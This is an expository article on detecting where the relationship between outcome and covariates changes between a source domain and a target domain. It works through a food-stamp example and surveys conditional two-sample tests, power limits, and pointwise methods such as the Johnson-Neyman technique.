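# Finding where the relationship between outcome and covariates changes across domains

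## What does it mean for a relationship to change in only part of the covariate space?

Organisations often train a predictive model on data from one place or period and use it in another. A hospital might buy a risk score built on other hospitals' patients, or a state agency might use a model from a neighbouring state. Statisticians call any difference between the two datasets' distributions a distribution shift. Such a shift often makes the model's predictions worse, usually more for some kinds of case than for others. This branch of statistics and machine learning looks for the kinds of case in which the relationship between the inputs and the outcome differs from the one in the training data.

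The *source* is the domain that supplied the training data, and the *target* is the domain where people use the model. P is the data distribution in the source, and Q is the data distribution in the target. Each case has *covariates* X, the recorded inputs, and an *outcome* Y, which the model is supposed to predict.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of food stamps, the American aid for buying food. An agency wants to predict from a household's attributes (X) whether it receives them (Y), and it trains a model in one state and uses it in another. The second state may have fewer poor households. This is *covariate shift*, a change in how common the different values of X are. Or the second state may have different eligibility rules, so that households with the same recorded attributes receive food stamps in one state but not the other. This is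 *conditional shift* (also called concept shift, outcome shift or Y|X-shift), a change in the distribution of Y among cases with the same X. Since the joint distribution of X and Y is the product of P(X) and P(Y | X), every distribution shift is one of these or both.

Real shifts mostly combine a change in the covariates with a change in the outcome's distribution given the covariates, and this second part, the conditional shift, matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined 169 source-target pairs from census and traffic tables in which a model lost more than eight points of accuracy. Conditional shift accounted for most of the loss in at least four fifths of the pairs. They suspect that missing variables are the reason, since a row in a table leaves out much more of what determines the outcome than a photograph does. Jin,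 Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 replication studies at 65 sites in the social sciences. Adjusting for covariates such as age, gender and education did not explain the differences between sites, even though the laboratories followed the same protocols as closely as they could. On a standardised scale, however, they often found the conditional shift to be smaller than the covariate shift, so its apparent size depends on the scale as well as the data.

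### A worked example

Now suppose the target state has a stricter rule for only one kind of household. We sort households into four cells by need, with the neediest in cell 4. The outcome rate is the share of households in a cell that receive food stamps. The numbers are invented.

| Cell | Share of source | Share of target | Outcome rate in source | Outcome rate in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
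| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The mean outcome in the source is 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8) = 0.50. In the target it is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.37, a fall of 0.13. With the target's shares and the source's rates, the mean would be 0.40. Covariate shift therefore accounts for 0.10 of the fall, because the target has more households of the kinds that seldom receive food stamps. The remaining 0.03 is conditional shift, which equals the gap in cell 4 (0.3) times that cell's share of the target (0.1).

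The split between covariate shift and conditional shift depends on whether the covariates or the rates are changed first. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) changes the covariates first, as above. Changing the rates first, with the source's shares still in place, would attribute 0.075 to conditional shift and 0.055 to covariate shift, because cell 4 makes up a quarter of the source. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) instead compares the two relationships over a shared covariate distribution, which gives most weight to values that are common in both domains. The gap of 0.3 in cell 4 is the same under all three methods.

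The gap averages 0.03 over the target, but it is 0.30 in a tenth of it. A simple model that predicts food stamps wherever the source rate is above one half is wrong in 30% of source cases and 33% of target cases. All of the extra error is in cell 4, where accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. The covariate shift moved the mean outcome by 0.10 but adds no error. Singh and colleagues raise the same concern about a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point drop may not matter clinically, but accuracy may have fallen much further for some group of patients.

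The same pattern appears in real data. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) compares heart disease in men and women, who take the place of the two states in the example above. Men in the data have a much higher rate of disease overall. The gap is wider at ages 45 to 55 and narrower at 56 to 62, and among younger people with high cholesterol and a high maximum heart rate, both sexes have similarly high rates.

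A *region* is any set of covariate values. When a region contains more than one cell, its mean outcome can change even if the relationship between outcome and covariates does not. For cells 1 to 3 combined, the mean outcome is 0.40 in the source and 0.36 in the target, although it is the same in both domains within each cell. The difference comes from a change in the mix of households across the cells. Xu and Vreeken compare outcomes region by region, so they subtract a penalty when the outcome inside a region still varies with the covariates. A difference within a region counts as conditional shift only if it remains among cases with the same X.

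Finding a region where the relationship changed does not explain why it changed. Even a true gap at fixed X can come from an unrecorded variable or a change in measurement. For example, when Liu and colleagues added English proficiency to an income model for use in Puerto Rico, the model's loss of accuracy relative to California shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. In Singh and colleagues' study, two hospitals extracted the count of emergency visits differently.

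### Any difference, a regression gap or a loss gap

What exactly should a method look for? The published methods differ on this, and their answers do not pick out the same regions.

The broadest target is any difference between P(Y | X = x) and Q(Y | X = x). Xu and Vreeken search for this kind of difference by scoring a region with a divergence between the two outcome distributions, a number that is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they differ more.

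A narrower measure of change is the *regression gap*, m_Q(x) − m_P(x), where m_P(x) and m_Q(x) are the mean outcomes at x in the source and target domains. Liu and colleagues fit one model of the outcome in each domain and look for the region where the two models' predictions differ by at least a threshold b. In the food stamp example, the regression gap is −0.3 in cell 4 and zero elsewhere, so the region is cell 4 for any positive b up to 0.3.

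The *loss gap* depends on a particular model as well as on the two domains. For a model f and a loss, which is the penalty for predicting f(x) when the outcome is y, Cai and colleagues write R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the expected loss at x in domains P and Q. The loss gap is R_Q(x) − R_P(x). Singh and colleagues test whether any region above a minimum size has an average loss gap greater than a tolerance τ, so they look only for regions where the model does worse in Q.

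How do these come apart? Take squared error, for which the expected loss has a simple form:

R(x) = Var(Y | X = x) + (f(x) − m(x))²

Suppose incomes in some cell average $50,000 in both domains, with a standard deviation of $5,000 in the source and $20,000 in the target. The regression gap is zero, but the distributions differ, and a model that predicts $50,000 has sixteen times the mean squared error in the target. A search that compares only means will miss this cell. This problem cannot arise with a yes-or-no outcome, because the proportion of yeses determines the whole distribution.

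A change can also make a model more accurate. If the food stamp rate in cell 4 rose from 0.8 to 0.95 instead of falling, the regression gap would be 0.15, but the model's error there would drop from 20% to 5% because it predicts food stamps in that cell. The change would matter to someone asking whether the two states treat the same household alike, but not to someone looking for households the model now fails. Whether a change reduces accuracy also depends on the model. A poor model that predicts *no* food stamps in cell 4 would become more accurate under the original change, with its error going from 80% to 50%.

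Changes in different cells can also cancel. Suppose cell 4 falls to 0.5 as before and cell 3 rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Cell 3 is twice as common as cell 4 in the target, so conditional shift contributes 0.2 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0 to the mean outcome. The model's overall error also stays at 30%, because the improvement in cell 3 offsets the deterioration in cell 4. The relationship has changed for 30% of the target, but checking only overall accuracy would not reveal it.

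The right target depends on the purpose. The loss gap is the natural choice for repairing a model already in use. It is a poor guide for understanding the two domains or building a new model, because it depends on both what changed in the world and the old model's predictions.

### Common support

We can directly compare the two conditional distributions only on the *common support*, the set of covariate values that occur in both domains. Suppose the target had a fifth cell, made up of households in a housing programme that the source state never ran. There would be no source rate to subtract, and collecting more source data would not supply one.

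The model may still do badly in the fifth cell. Cai and colleagues attribute such losses to covariate shift, because the training data contained few or no cases of this kind, and they suggest collecting data on those cases. A search that finds nothing in the fifth cell is not evidence that the old relationship holds there.

Xu and Vreeken state the requirement as *positivity*, which means that at every covariate value that occurs, a case must have some chance of coming from either population. In a finite dataset, regions meet this requirement to different degrees. Cell 4 is on the common support, but a sample of 100 target households would contain only about ten from it, too few to estimate a rate reliably. Xu and Vreeken therefore multiply a region's difference by a factor based on the geometric mean of its shares in the two populations, which gives less weight to regions that are rare in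 either one. For cell 4 that mean is √(0.25 × 0.1), or about 0.16, compared with 0.32 for cell 1.

### Why the search needs outcomes from the target

Monitoring a model's inputs alone cannot detect a pure conditional shift, in which the relationship between outcome and covariates changes but the distribution of X stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a short argument for this. A monitor without outcome labels computes some function T(X) of the inputs. If the distribution of X has not changed, then neither has the distribution of T(X), whatever has happened to the outcomes. Detecting such a shift therefore requires outcomes, which may arrive months later or cost money to collect, whereas the inputs of new cases are usually recorded immediately.

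In the food stamp example, the covariates shifted too, and a monitor could detect that. But the monitor's readings would have been exactly the same had the rate in cell 4 stayed at 0.8. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, use such a pair of targets, with identical inputs and different hidden labels, to prove a limit on classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. They show that a label-free rule that is reliable for every class under both targets must return needlessly large sets under one of them, however much unlabelled data it has. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that, for an arbitrary classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine the target accuracy only if one's assumptions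 about the shift already determine Q(Y | X).

Such assumptions exist, but the answer then rests on the assumption rather than on evidence. If only the covariates shifted, the mean outcome in the target must be 0.40. Under *label shift*, the overall frequency of the outcome changes while recipients and non-recipients each keep their own distribution of covariates. In the source, the non-recipients fall into the four cells in shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The target has the same shares, so under label shift nobody in the target receives food stamps. The same inputs are therefore consistent with means of 0.40, 0.37 and 0. Assuming pure covariate shift would also rule out conditional shift before looking for it.

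In the replication studies of Jin and colleagues, the measured covariate shift often bounded the strength of the conditional shift. This bound helps set the width of a prediction interval, but it doesn't show at which covariate values the relationship changed. Jin and colleagues limit the finding to settings where the sites are trying to do the same thing.

Monitors that don't use labels also raise alarms over harmless shifts. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested 15 existing detectors and one of their own on 14 datasets. On the Adult income data, accuracy was 9.4 points higher after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm almost every time. The new detector raised no alarm there, but it almost always raised a false alarm on a hospital readmissions dataset where accuracy had also risen. The paper lists conditional shift as outside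 the detector's scope.

The search for regions starts from labelled cases in both domains, but labelled target cases are often scarce. Cai and colleagues describe an employment model whose accuracy falls from 70% in West Virginia, where the training data came from, to 61% in Maryland. An analyst may have enough labelled cases from Maryland to evaluate a model but too few to train a new one.

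## Can one test whether the relationship changed anywhere at all?

Before searching for the region where the relationship between outcome and covariates changed, an analyst with labelled cases from both domains may want to test whether it changed at all. A *conditional two-sample test* checks whether Y given X has the same distribution in both domains, regardless of the distributions of X. The usual correction for a shift in the covariates is to retrain the model with more weight on source cases that resemble the target cases. This is sound if only the covariates shifted, but it can fail if the relationship changed too.

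The null hypothesis is that P(Y | X = x) = Q(Y | X = x) at every x, except on a set of values with probability zero. The alternative is that the two distributions differ on a set of covariate values with positive probability, however small. Most of the tests below assume that the same covariate values occur in both domains, so we can measure this probability in either the source or the target.

Suppose we put all the cases in one table and add a column Z for the domain each case came from. The null hypothesis then holds exactly when Y is independent of Z given X. In the food stamp example, this means that once we know a household's attributes, learning which state it lives in does not help us predict whether it receives food stamps.

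If a standard two-sample test on the pairs (X, Y) rejects, that does not show that the relationship between them changed. The joint distribution of X and Y changes whenever the distribution of X does, so the test can reject because of covariate shift alone, as Zhu and Zhao point out in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026). Suppose the rate in cell 4 had stayed at 0.8. Households in cell 1 that receive food stamps would still make up 5% of the source and 8% of the target, because cell 1 is more common in the target. With enough data, the test would reject even though the relationship had not changed.

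With only four cells, an easy solution is to compare the two states' rates within each cell. Given 1,000 households from each state, cell 4 would hold about 250 from the source and 100 from the target, and the 0.3 gap between their rates would be more than five standard errors. This works because many households share a cell. If X includes a continuous covariate such as exact income, no two households have the same X, so there are no cells to compare.

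### A test that is always valid has no power

The *level* of a test is the highest rate of false rejections it allows, often 5%. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a change when there is one. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) prove a limit on power when the covariates are continuous. If a test's false rejection rate is at most α for every pair of distributions that satisfies the null hypothesis, its power is at most α against every pair that violates it.

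At the 5% level, such a test detects even an enormous change at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random without looking at the data. The theorem holds at every sample size, so collecting more data does not help, and it holds even if all the covariates and outcomes lie in a bounded range. In ordinary two-sample testing, by contrast, permutation tests can control false rejections for all distributions and still detect many differences.

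Suppose that need is a continuous score, and that at every score between 3 and 4, 80% of source households and 50% of target households receive food stamps. The relationship between need and receiving food stamps then differs between the source and the target.

Suppose instead that we cut the range into a billion thin stripes, alternately red and blue. In both states, 80% of the households in red stripes and 50% of those in blue stripes receive food stamps. But almost all the source households fall in red stripes, and almost all the target households fall in blue ones. The two states have the same rate at any exact score, so the null hypothesis holds and the difference in their overall rates is entirely due to covariate shift.

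A sample of a few thousand households would look the same in either case, because it would almost never contain two households from the same stripe. We can also choose the stripes after the analyst has chosen the test, so the test cannot take advantage of where they lie. A test that is valid for every null hypothesis rejects at most 5% of the time in the striped case. It must therefore reject at most about 5% of the time in the original case too, and by making the stripes ever thinner we can drop the "about". Fine detail in X can imitate a dependence on the domain. (The theorem assumes that the outcome is continuous too, but a yes-or-no outcome is easier to picture.)

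The proof relies heavily on *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2020), which proved the corresponding result for tests of whether Y is independent of Z given X. That result assumes that the cases are independent draws of all three variables, so the number of source cases is random. In a two-sample problem, the numbers of cases are fixed at n₁ from the source and n₂ from the target. Lee and colleagues therefore imagine a much larger random sample. They apply the two-sample test to its first n₁ source cases and first n₂ target cases, and accept the null hypothesis if there are too few of either. This procedure is a valid conditional independence test, so its power is at most α. As the imagined sample grows, the chance of having too few cases goes to zero, so the power of the two-sample test is also at most α.

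It is implausible that eligibility for food stamps works in stripes, so we can make testing possible by excluding such cases by assumption. If we assume that the outcome's distribution varies smoothly with X, households with nearly equal scores can stand in for households with equal scores. Or we can assume that certain functions of X, such as the mean outcome or the density ratio, are regular enough to estimate well. The stripes violate this assumption as well, because the density ratio would jump between tiny and enormous values a billion times.

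So every useful test assumes something about X, and if that assumption is false, the test can reject even when the relationship hasn't changed. Lee and colleagues propose two general ways to build a test, which differ in what they assume.

### Converting a conditional independence test

The null hypothesis is equivalent to the independence of Y and Z given X, so we could label each case with its domain, Z, and run an existing conditional independence test. For example, Shah and Peters' generalised covariance measure predicts Y and Z separately from X, multiplies the two prediction errors for each case, and tests whether the products average zero. If source households receive food stamps more often than their attributes predict, the average moves away from zero.

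The difficulty is again that the group sizes are fixed. In a random sample of 4,000 cases from an equal mixture of the domains, the number of source cases would be about 2,000, with a standard deviation of 32. If an analyst instead collects exactly 2,000 cases from each domain, that number doesn't vary. For the generalised covariance measure, the difference becomes negligible in large samples, but Lee and colleagues give an example of a statistic for which it doesn't. That statistic multiplies the error in predicting Z by Y itself, rather than by the error in predicting Y. Fixing the group sizes changes its variance under the null hypothesis, so the usual critical value is wrong.

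Their solution is to put the random variation back:

1. Choose a total ñ slightly smaller than the number of cases n.
2. Draw the number of source cases from a binomial distribution with ñ trials and success probability n₁/n. The remainder of ñ is the number of target cases.
3. If either number exceeds the cases available, accept the null hypothesis.
4. Otherwise take that many cases from each domain, shuffle them together, and run the conditional independence test.

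The shuffled cases now behave like independent draws of X, Y and Z. The total is ñ = k*n, rounded down, with

k* = 1 + c − √((1 + c)² − 1), where c = 3 log(1/ε) / (2 min(n₁, n₂)).

The parameter ε limits the chance that a given domain runs out of cases. With 2,000 cases per domain and ε = 0.13, the procedure keeps 3,785 of the 4,000 cases, while an exact binomial calculation would let it keep 3,930. If the original test has the right level and a power that approaches one for some class of distributions, so does the converted test. The conversion adds no assumptions to those of the original test.

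In simulations, losing cases to subsampling reduced power by three percentage points on average, and never by more than seven, compared with the same tests on truly random samples. In samples of 2,000, subsampling lowered the false rejection rate of RCIT, a kernel-based test, from 50% to 4.8%. But it raised the rate of another test, WGSC with random forests for its predictions, from near 5% to between 25% and 28%. The guarantee concerns large samples, so one still has to check the particular combination of test and prediction method.

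### Reweighting one domain to match the other

The alternative is to remove the covariate shift first and then compare the joint distributions after all. Let r(x) = f_P(x)/f_Q(x) be the *density ratio*, which is how much more common a covariate value is in the source than in the target. The null hypothesis holds exactly when

f_P(x, y) = r(x) f_Q(x, y)

for all x and y. If we weight each target case by r(x), the target's covariates match the source's, and any remaining difference in the joint distribution must be conditional shift.

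In the food stamp example, the weights for cells 1 to 4 are 0.625, 0.83, 1.25 and 2.5. After weighting, each cell makes up a quarter of the target, as in the source, and cells 1 to 3 match completely. But recipients in cell 4 make up 20% of the source and only 12.5% of the weighted target.

To detect such a difference, Lee and colleagues train a *domain classifier*, a model that predicts which domain a case came from. If nobody can tell source cases from weighted target cases by looking at X and Y, the two distributions agree. They train the classifier on half the data, weighting the target cases in its loss function. They split the other half again, using one part to estimate the density ratio and the other to compute the test statistic. Suppose this last part has m cases from each domain. Define

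A₁ = the share of the m source cases that the classifier assigns to the source,

A₂ = the average over the m target cases of r̂(x) if the classifier assigns the case to the target, and of 0 if it does not,

T = √m (A₁ + A₂ − 1) / √(s₁² + s₂²),

where r̂ is the estimated ratio and s₁² and s₂² are the sample variances of the terms that go into A₁ and A₂. In large samples T has a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, so a test at the 5% level rejects when T exceeds 1.645.

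The test subtracts 1 because, under the null hypothesis, the shares of source and weighted target cases that are classified correctly add up to 1 for any classifier. The source and the weighted target then have the same distribution, so a classifier that assigns 70% of source cases to the source also assigns 70% of the weighted target to the source, and the remaining 30% to the target. Poor weights cause false rejections, but a poor classifier only reduces the power of the test.

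In the food stamp example, the best possible classifier has A₁ + A₂ = 1.075 on average, which is an accuracy of 53.75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even with this classifier and the true weights, m has to be about 185 before the average value of T reaches 1.645. The fall of 30 percentage points in cell 4 produces a weak signal because the classifier can only guess in the other three cells.

The kernel version replaces the classifier with a kernel, which measures how similar two cases are. It adds the average similarity between two source cases to the weighted average similarity between two target cases, then subtracts twice the weighted average similarity between a source case and a target case. With a suitable kernel, this quantity (the squared maximum mean discrepancy) is zero only if the distributions are identical. Using all pairs of cases gives the most power but requires a bootstrap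 simulation to find the critical value. Using separate pairs or blocks of cases gives the test statistic a normal distribution and needs less computation.

Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, earlier built a test on the same principle, but with ranks. They give every case a score V(x, y), the probability or density of y given x in the source divided by that in the target. They take one target case and a batch of source cases, and compute U, the share of these cases that score lower than the target case, breaking ties at random. To allow for covariate shift, they weight each case by how much more common its covariates are in the target than in the source. Under the null hypothesis, U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the relationship changed, target cases tend to have outcomes more typical of the target, so their scores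 are low and U averages less than one half.

They repeat this for K target cases, each with its own batch so that the results are independent, and compute

T = √(12K) (1/2 − the mean of U).

The 12 appears because a uniform variable between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12. In the food stamp example, with large batches and the true ratios, the mean of U would fall only to about 0.47.

The version published in 2024 uses a weighted rank-sum statistic, which Lee and colleagues show is a special case of their density-ratio framework. *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics with Application to Conditional Distribution Testing* (Chen and Lei, 2025) modifies the statistic so that small errors in the estimated ratios cancel to a first approximation.

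The rank test needs two ratios, the score V and the covariate ratio. A bad estimate of V reduces the test's power, whereas a bad estimate of the covariate ratio makes the test invalid. Hu and Lei point out that the covariate ratio doesn't involve outcomes, so an analyst can estimate it from unlabelled target cases and save the scarce labelled ones for the score.

### How well do these tests work?

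Lee and colleagues compared the tests at the 5% level on simulated data with ten covariates, repeating each setting 500 times. In their simplest scenario, the outcome is a linear function of the covariates plus heavy-tailed noise, and the change raises outcomes in the target domain by 0.5 at every covariate value. In one version, the means of four covariates differ by one standard deviation between domains, and the density ratio is unbounded. In the other, every covariate lies between −0.5 and 0.5 in both domains, which bounds the ratio. The table gives their results at the largest sample size, 2,000.

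| Test | False rejections, ratio unbounded | Power, ratio unbounded | False rejections, ratio bounded | Power, ratio bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 2.4% | 8.8% | 6.4% | 99.0% |
| Kernel, all pairs | 7.0% | 9.4% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Weighted rank-sum | 3.0% | 68.8% | 6.2% | 99.6% |
| Debiased rank-sum | 6.0% | 67.4% | 4.4% | 99.4% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 4.4% | 70.2% | 6.0% | 93.0% |
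| RCIT | 4.8% | 61.0% | 4.0% | 96.2% |

All six tests nearly always detect the change when the ratio is bounded. When it is unbounded, the classifier and kernel tests almost never detect it, because a few target cases with huge weights dominate the statistic. The two conditional independence tests also lose power, but far less.

The ranking is different when the change is mainly in the spread of the outcome, as in the income example where the mean stayed at $50,000. In one such scenario, the generalised covariance measure rejected in only 4.2% of samples of 2,000, no more often than under the null hypothesis, because it tests for a difference in means and the means barely differed. RCIT detected the change 98% of the time. Among the density-ratio tests, the kernel test with all pairs reached 100% when the ratio was bounded, while the weighted rank-sum test stayed between 3% and 8%. So a test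 that is valid for the hypothesis of *any* change may have almost no power against a large class of changes.

False rejections are the more serious problem, and extra data can make them more frequent. When Hu and Lei used random forests to estimate the density ratio in a simulation with five covariates, their test falsely rejected in 21.5% of trials with 200 target cases and in every trial with 5,000, using batches of 50. The estimated weights became more accurate as the sample grew, but the test also became more sensitive, and the remaining error was large enough to look like a change. When the true ratio replaced the estimate, the test falsely rejected in 5.6% of trials with 5,000 cases, even though random forests still supplied the score.

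Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a scenario where the density ratio is unbounded near the edge of the covariates' range. The kernel test with all pairs falsely rejected 60% of the time at a sample size of 200 and 83% at 2,000. The false rejection rate also depends on how the analyst divides the data. In the simple linear scenario with a bounded ratio and 200 cases, the same test falsely rejected 81% of the time when 20% of the data went to estimating the ratio, and 9% when 80% did. Using more data to estimate the ratio leaves less for the comparison, which reduces power in small samples.

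Lee and colleagues also sampled from two real datasets in a way that let them know whether the relationship differed. One dataset contains diamond prices with six covariates, and the other contains the critical temperatures of superconductors with 81. For the diamonds, most of the density-ratio tests had a false rejection rate close to 5%, whether they estimated the ratio with linear or kernel logistic regression. For the superconductors, the errors in the ratio from linear logistic regression were orders of magnitude larger, and several tests, especially those using classifiers, rejected too often. Kernel logistic regression largely corrected this, but it raised the running time of the simplest kernel test from 0.13 to 10.9 seconds at 2,000 cases.

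These trials are fairly undemanding. To make the null hypothesis true, Lee and colleagues drew outcomes independently of the covariates in both domains. This makes it unusually easy to predict Y from X, a step on which many conditional independence tests depend. Even so, the generalised covariance measure's false rejection rate tended to rise with sample size on the superconductor data.

An analyst with real data doesn't know the true ratio, so Hu and Lei suggest deciding whether to believe a rejection by checking how well the model behind the ratio classifies new cases by domain. They tried this on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, which they divided into two domains by wind speed before removing wind speed from the covariates. The median p-value over 1,000 random splits of the data was at most 0.003 with linear logistic regression and between 0.29 and 0.50 with a neural network. The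 neural network misclassified 8% to 17% of new cases and the linear model 20% to 74%, so Hu and Lei trust the neural network and do not reject.

That seems the better choice, but a model can classify cases by domain with 8% error only if the covariates nearly determine the domain, so the common support is thin. A large p-value may then reflect a lack of comparable cases instead of a stable relationship. When Hu and Lei divided the same data by the outcome itself, which certainly changes the relationship, they rejected the hypothesis of no change with both models.

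### Comparing distributions through flows

Zhu and Zhao avoid the density ratio. Their test uses *flow matching*, a method for training generative models, which are models that produce new data resembling their training data. Draw a starting point Z₀ from a normal distribution and a time t between 0 and 1, and let Zₜ = (1 − t)Z₀ + tY be the point reached at time t on the straight line from Z₀ to the outcome. Many such lines pass near any point z. Their average velocity among cases with covariates x is

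v(t, z, x) = E[Y − Z₀ | Zₜ = z, X = x].

Under regularity conditions, these velocities determine the whole distribution of Y given x. The source and target therefore have the same conditional distribution exactly when they have the same velocities.

Zhu and Zhao fit a single v to the pooled cases, along with a domain classifier that uses t, Zₜ and X. For each case, they multiply the error of the velocity prediction by the error of the domain prediction. The average of this product is zero at every t, z and x exactly when the two domains have the same velocities, and they use a kernel statistic to test whether it is. This avoids fitting v separately in each domain and comparing the fits. Under the null hypothesis, the difference between those fits would be entirely fitting error, whose distribution is hard to work out.

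This is the idea behind the generalised covariance measure, with the point Zₜ added to the predictors. Adding Zₜ makes the test sensitive to changes in spread as well as in the mean. The statistic is normally distributed in large samples, so the test needs no bootstrap. The condition on the fitting errors is mild. Both must go to zero, and their product must shrink faster than 1/√n, so a very good domain classifier can make up for a mediocre velocity model.

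With 2,000 simulated cases per domain, five covariates and a small shift in the mean, the flow-matching test had a power of 64.8%, compared with 45.2% for Hu and Lei's test using linear logistic regression. When the standard deviation of the noise doubled and the mean stayed the same, the power was 100% and 6.4%, respectively. A linear model cannot represent a change in spread, so this comparison puts Hu and Lei's method at a disadvantage, though the method can also use a more flexible model. With 100 covariates and no change in the relationship, their test with linear logistic regression falsely detected a change 47.4% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the flow-matching test.

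The flow-matching test was not always the most powerful. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (Gao et al., 2026) compares real outcomes in one domain with outcomes generated by a model of the other domain. With 100 covariates, three outcomes and a doubled standard deviation, a version of this test using a diffusion model had 100% power, against 56.6% for flow matching.

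Zhu and Zhao also applied their test to an HIV trial, comparing 532 patients who took zidovudine alone with 522 who took it with didanosine. The outcomes were two immune-cell counts after about 20 weeks, and the covariates were age, weight and the same two counts before treatment. The test gave a p-value of 0.002. But the trial assigned treatments at random, so the covariates should have the same distribution in both groups. An ordinary two-sample test would also have been valid, and the example provides little evidence of how well the method handles covariate shift in practice.

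### Changes too small to matter

Suppose the food stamp rate in cell 4 had fallen from 0.80 to 0.79. With a million households from each state, the difference would be more than six standard errors. A good test would reject equality, but no agency would rebuild its model over so small a change. In *Practically significant differences between conditional distribution functions*, Dette, Möllenhoff and Wied (2025) argue that exact equality is rarely if ever true and therefore seldom worth testing. They cite the statistician John Tukey, who wrote that the effects of any two treatments always differ "in some decimal place".

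They propose to test whether the difference exceeds a threshold Δ that the analyst considers relevant. At a chosen x, let F_P(y | x) and F_Q(y | x) be the probabilities that the outcome is at most y in the source and in the target. The squared distance between the two distributions is

D² = ∫ (F_P(y | x) − F_Q(y | x))² dy,

taken over a range of outcomes that matters for the application. The null hypothesis is now D ≤ Δ. The test rejects when the estimate of D² exceeds Δ² + qV, where V measures how much the estimate moves as one recomputes it on growing portions of the data, and q is a constant, about 1.75 at the 5% level. As the samples grow, the probability of rejection goes to zero if D is below Δ and to one if it is above. More data thus makes the test less likely to reject a trivial change, which is the opposite of what happens with exact equality.

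The test has two limitations. It examines one covariate value at a time, although Dette and colleagues say it could be extended to an average over X. It also assumes that, for each y, the probability of an outcome of at most y is a known curve applied to a linear function of the covariates. This assumption rules out the stripes and lets the estimate at x use cases at other covariate values.

In an application to German incomes, Dette and colleagues based the threshold Δ on inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 7.4% between 2013 and 2020, so they computed how far apart the two years' income distributions would be if every income had risen by exactly that much. They then tested whether the actual distance, given education, experience and part-time work, was greater. The p-value was 0.031 for people at the 10th percentile of both education and experience, 0.12 at the median and 0.012 at the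 90th percentile. Dette and colleagues suggest that incomes rose more for people at the extremes than for those in the middle.

Their own estimates give little support for this reading. The estimated squared distance was 0.028 at both the median and the 90th percentile. The test results differ because the noise measure, V, was 0.024 at the median and 0.010 at the 90th percentile. Rejecting at one covariate value but not at another does not show that the change was larger at the first.

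### A rejection names no region

The tests that cover the whole covariate space have a different limitation. A rejection is evidence that the relationship differs for some covariate values, but it doesn't identify which ones. In the earlier example, the rate fell by 30 percentage points in cell 4, and the best domain classifier has an accuracy of 53.75%. The best classifier would have the same accuracy if the rate had instead fallen by 7.5 points in each of the four cells. The agency should look for a new rule that affects the neediest households in the first case and for something that affects everyone in the second, but it can't use the classifier's accuracy to tell the two cases apart.

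## How can the difference be mapped point by point?

A pointwise map estimates how much the outcome differs between the two domains at each covariate value x, and how much of that difference could be noise. The agency could use such a map to distinguish a new rule for the neediest households from a small change affecting everyone. Like the overall tests, a pointwise map depends on some assumption about how smoothly things vary with X.

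### Where two straight lines differ

The oldest method comes from educational research. In 1936 Palmer Johnson and Jerzy Neyman published a way to compare two groups when the difference between them depends on another measurement, such as an earlier test score. *On the Johnson-Neyman Technique and Some Extensions Thereof* (Potthoff, 1963) describes the result as a region of predictor values where one would reject the hypothesis that both groups have the same expected score. If the groups are the source and target, this is the region where the regression gap is statistically significant.

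The method fits a straight line in each domain, with intercept a and slope b, and subtracts one from the other:

d(x) = (a_Q − a_P) + (b_Q − b_P)x

SE(x)² = σ² [1/n_P + 1/n_Q + (x − x̄_P)²/S_P + (x − x̄_Q)²/S_Q]

Here SE is the standard error of the gap, σ² is the variance of the outcomes around the lines, n is the number of cases, x̄ is the mean of the covariate, and S is the sum of its squared deviations from that mean. The gap is significant wherever |d(x)| exceeds t·SE(x), where t is the usual critical value. Setting the two equal and squaring gives a quadratic equation in x, whose solutions are the borders of the region.

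Suppose the outcome is a household's monthly food aid in dollars and the covariate is a need score from 0 to 10. We have 50 households from each state. In both samples the score has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and payments scatter around the lines with a standard deviation of $50. Then SE(x)² = 100 + 16(x − 5)². The fitted gap, target minus source, is d(x) = −10 − 12(x − 5). With 96 degrees of freedom, t is 1.985, and the borders are at 1.10 and 5.93. The target state seems to pay less to households above 5.93 and more to households below 1.10.

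This region is too large. Each t test has a 5% false rejection rate at a score chosen in advance, but the region comes from trying every score. Even if the two true lines were identical, the procedure would report a region somewhere between 0 and 10 in about 14% of samples.

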